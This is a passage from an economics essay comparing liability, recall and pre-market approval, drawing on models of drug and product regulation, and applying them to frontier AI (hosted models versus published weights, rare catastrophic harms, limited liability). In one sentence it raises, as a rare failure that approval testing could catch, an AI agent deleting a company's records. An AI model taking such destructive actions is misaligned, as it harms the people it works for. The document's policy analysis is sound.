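Under liability, the firm pays for each year that a bad product stays on the market. The harm to others is 2.6 a year, because society's loss of 2 already counts the firm's profit of 0.6. A firm paying the full 2.6 would be too cautious, since it would bear the whole loss from a bad product but receive only part of the benefit from a good one. It would give up testing too early, release too late and recall too soon. A charge of 1.8 would make it recall at the right time, because its gain of 0.6 from a good product and loss of 1.2 from a bad one would be in the same proportion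 as society's. But the firm would still pay the full cost of testing, while its gains and losses would be only 60 per cent of society's. It would therefore test too little, abandoning products too early after bad results and releasing them too early after good ones.

If the regulator can only order recalls, the firm pays no damages, so it keeps testing longer after bad results than it would under liability. When testing is cheap, the firm also releases the product sooner. It still always does some testing, because the regulator would immediately recall a product released at the recall point.

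Under prior authorisation, the regulator controls both release and recall, and the firm decides only when to give up testing. The firm persists too long if approval is worth more to it than to society, and gives up too early if approval is worth less. Suppose the best approval standard is 85 per cent. Leaving recall aside, an approved product brings society 0.55 a year on average (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2). A firm that earns 0.6 will therefore spend slightly too much on poor products. A liability of 0.33 a year for bad products, only about an eighth of the full harm, would correct this by lowering the firm's expected earnings to 0.55. A firm that earns 0.3 already gives up too early, and any liability would make it give up even earlier.

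| Spillover from a good product | Better tool, if only one is available | Best mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | Liability | Liability for the full harm |
| Small | Liability | Authorisation with partial liability |
| Moderate | Authorisation | Authorisation with a little liability |
| Large | Authorisation | Lenient authorisation and no liability |

When a regulator combines approval and recall with liability, it already decides when a product enters and leaves the market, so liability serves only to stop firms from spending too much on testing products with poor prospects.

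Henry and colleagues compare this pattern with existing regulation. Ordinary consumer goods rely mainly on liability, aircraft on liability and fairly light certification, and drugs on authorisation. The match is loose, because drugs have large spillovers and so approval should be lenient under the model, yet drug trials take years. Henry and colleagues suggest that research subsidies, which also encourage testing, may allow a stricter standard. The US Supreme Court has not applied one rule to all approved products either. It protected the maker of a medical device from lawsuits under state law in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but refused to protect the maker of a drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

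This model, like Henry and Ottaviani's earlier one, leaves out firms that know their products are weak. A lenient standard without liability would attract such firms.

### Paying for tests with early sales

Conditional approval, such as the FDA's Accelerated Approval, lets a firm sell a drug during its Phase III trial. In *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025) ask how a regulator should use conditional approval to obtain a trial that the firm might not otherwise fund. Only the firm knows what the trial will cost. The regulator can let the firm sell to some or all patients during the trial, and can promise an easier final standard than it would choose after seeing the results. Xu and colleagues call this promise leniency.

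In a hypothetical example, a drug could earn $100 million during the trial and $300 million afterwards. Early sales to the whole market would add $100 million to later earnings, because doctors would already know the drug. The drug has a 25 per cent chance of meeting the normal final standard and a 40 per cent chance of meeting an easier one. The table shows the most the firm would pay for the trial.

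| | Normal final standard | Easier final standard |
|---|---|---|
| No early sales | $75 million | $120 million |
| Early sales to half the market | $137.5 million | $190 million |
| Early sales to the whole market | $200 million | $260 million |

If the regulator is sure that the trial costs less than $75 million, it doesn't need to offer the firm anything. It should still allow early sales of a promising drug, because patients benefit. If the trial might cost more, the regulator has to offer early sales, an easier standard, or both. Otherwise, it has to accept that the firm may drop the drug.

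The choice between early sales and an easier approval standard depends on how promising the drug is. Early sales expose patients to a doubtful drug immediately, while an easier standard does harm only if the trial result falls between it and the stricter one. In Xu and colleagues' estimates, the least promising drugs worth testing get an easier standard but no early sales, while the most promising get full early sales but no easier standard.

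Leniency meant to encourage research is hard to distinguish from poor regulation in practice. Xu and colleagues cite a study of 46 cancer drug uses that received final approval after conditional approval. Nine of them lacked statistically significant evidence of benefit. The FDA may have accepted weak evidence to encourage research, or it may have been reluctant to remove drugs that patients were taking.

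In the model, the firm and the regulator share a belief about how well the drug works. If a firm instead knew that its drug would fail, it could still earn $100 million from early sales while running a $60 million trial. Early sales therefore weaken deterrence, as early milestone rewards do. They also give firms a reason to delay the trial, and the FDA now requires firms to start the trial before it grants conditional approval.

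### When a veto helps to sell the product

A veto can also benefit some firms. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, testing for approval gives buyers more information about a product before they try it, so they may switch to a regulated product sooner, even if an unregulated rival looks slightly better at first. They also respond more readily to lower prices.

A simpler example shows why information alone can raise sales. A buyer has software worth 13 a year to her. New products are equally likely to be worth 20 or 4, an average of 12, and switching back is impractical. If she cannot tell them apart, she keeps what she has. If a regulator reliably keeps the bad ones off the market, she switches. The makers of good products then gain customers without improving anything, and the maker of her old software loses her as a customer.

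Some evidence supports this. Carpenter and colleagues cite research by Marc Law that associates state food regulation in the United States with higher consumption of the regulated foods. But those rules only partly resembled approval regulation, and other changes could also have raised consumption.

AI customers would respond in the same way only if the tests covered something they care about. A bank choosing a model to write software wants to know how often the model makes mistakes, but might pay nothing extra for proof that it cannot help build a weapon. Customers would also have to trust the regulator, receive the results in a form they can use, and know that they are getting the approved version.

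The effect should be strongest for faults that customers cannot easily find on their own. Many customers can try a new model for a few dollars and go back to the old one if they dislike it, so they need little help judging everyday quality. They would learn more from approval about rare failures, such as an AI agent deleting a company's records. Less familiar developers might gain most from approval, because customers already trust well-known ones.

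### Hosted models and released weights

Most of these models were written with drugs, mergers or consumer products in mind. One exception is Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2026). Their regulator first chooses between releasing an AI system immediately and running a limited trial, or sandbox, then uses what it learns to decide whether to release the system publicly or remove it. They find that this achieves the best outcome for society, but that a tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes.

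The following conclusions about frontier AI are inferences from the game-theoretic models. First, how easily a developer can undo a release depends on how it released the AI model. A developer can switch off a model that customers reach only through its servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a recall stops only the official downloads.

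If a perfect test of the product with a 60 per cent chance of being good took the whole first year and cost 4, testing first would be worth 14 (18 − 4).

| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, free recall | 16 | 14 |
| Hosted model, recall costs 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Published weights, no recall | −8 | 14 |

The models therefore support approving a hosted AI model early and with limits if it is easy to switch off, then monitoring it closely and recalling it quickly if necessary. For published weights, they support testing as if the decision were final. A developer could also host the model for a year and publish the weights only if nothing went wrong, although a year of hosted use would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards.

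Switching off a hosted model becomes more disruptive as customers come to depend on it. Developers have a commercial reason to encourage that dependence, much as the firm in Ottaviani and Wickelgren's analysis makes its product harder to withdraw. A regulator could reduce the disruption by requiring developers to keep an older approved model ready as a replacement.

### Harms that come too fast or cost too much

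A recall is useful only if warning signs appear before most of the harm, because switching off a model does not undo damage it has already helped cause, such as an attack on a power grid. In the example with a free recall, releasing first is better than testing first only if a harmful product causes less than 25 in damage in its first year. If it could cause 30, the regulator should require the test even for a hosted model.

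Henry and colleagues also consider harm that arrives as a single event. Until it happens, everyone grows more confident that the product is safe. Once it happens, the firm has incurred its liability and has no reason to recall the product, so the regulator must order the recall. When disasters are rare, a period without one is weak evidence of safety. If an AI model has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous only to 37.5 per cent. For harms of this kind, the game-theoretic models support strict testing before release, with recall as a backup.

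Liability has a similar weakness, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer could pay at most $150 billion, its expected liability is only $1.5 billion, so it still expects to profit from the release. Its expected liability would be the same if the possible harm were $10 trillion.

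Liability can often replace approval for smaller harms that courts can trace to a model, such as a customer's lost data, but it can only supplement approval for the largest harms. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough alone. When tests were cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even if developers could not pay for all the harm.

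Large developers have a weak claim to easier treatment in return for testing. Frontier models are cheap to test in Xu and colleagues' terms, because the estimated $5 million to $50 million is tiny compared with the profit from approval. A regulator should not need to offer early sales or an easier standard to get them tested. Henry and colleagues' reason for lifting liability from products with large spillovers is also weak here, because a developer expecting billions from approval won't abandon testing to save a few million. Liability might still discourage it from training a model.

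Developers that give their weights away are a harder case. Nearly all the benefit of a good AI model goes to other people, so Henry and colleagues' analysis implies that these developers should be spared liability and face easier approval. But nobody can recall the weights, which is a reason to make approval stricter. Public money for testing would ease this conflict, because the regulator could then demand thorough tests without driving these developers away. Henry and colleagues note that an unlimited subsidy for testing could in principle achieve the best outcome, but the government would have to raise the money and decide which AI models to subsidize.
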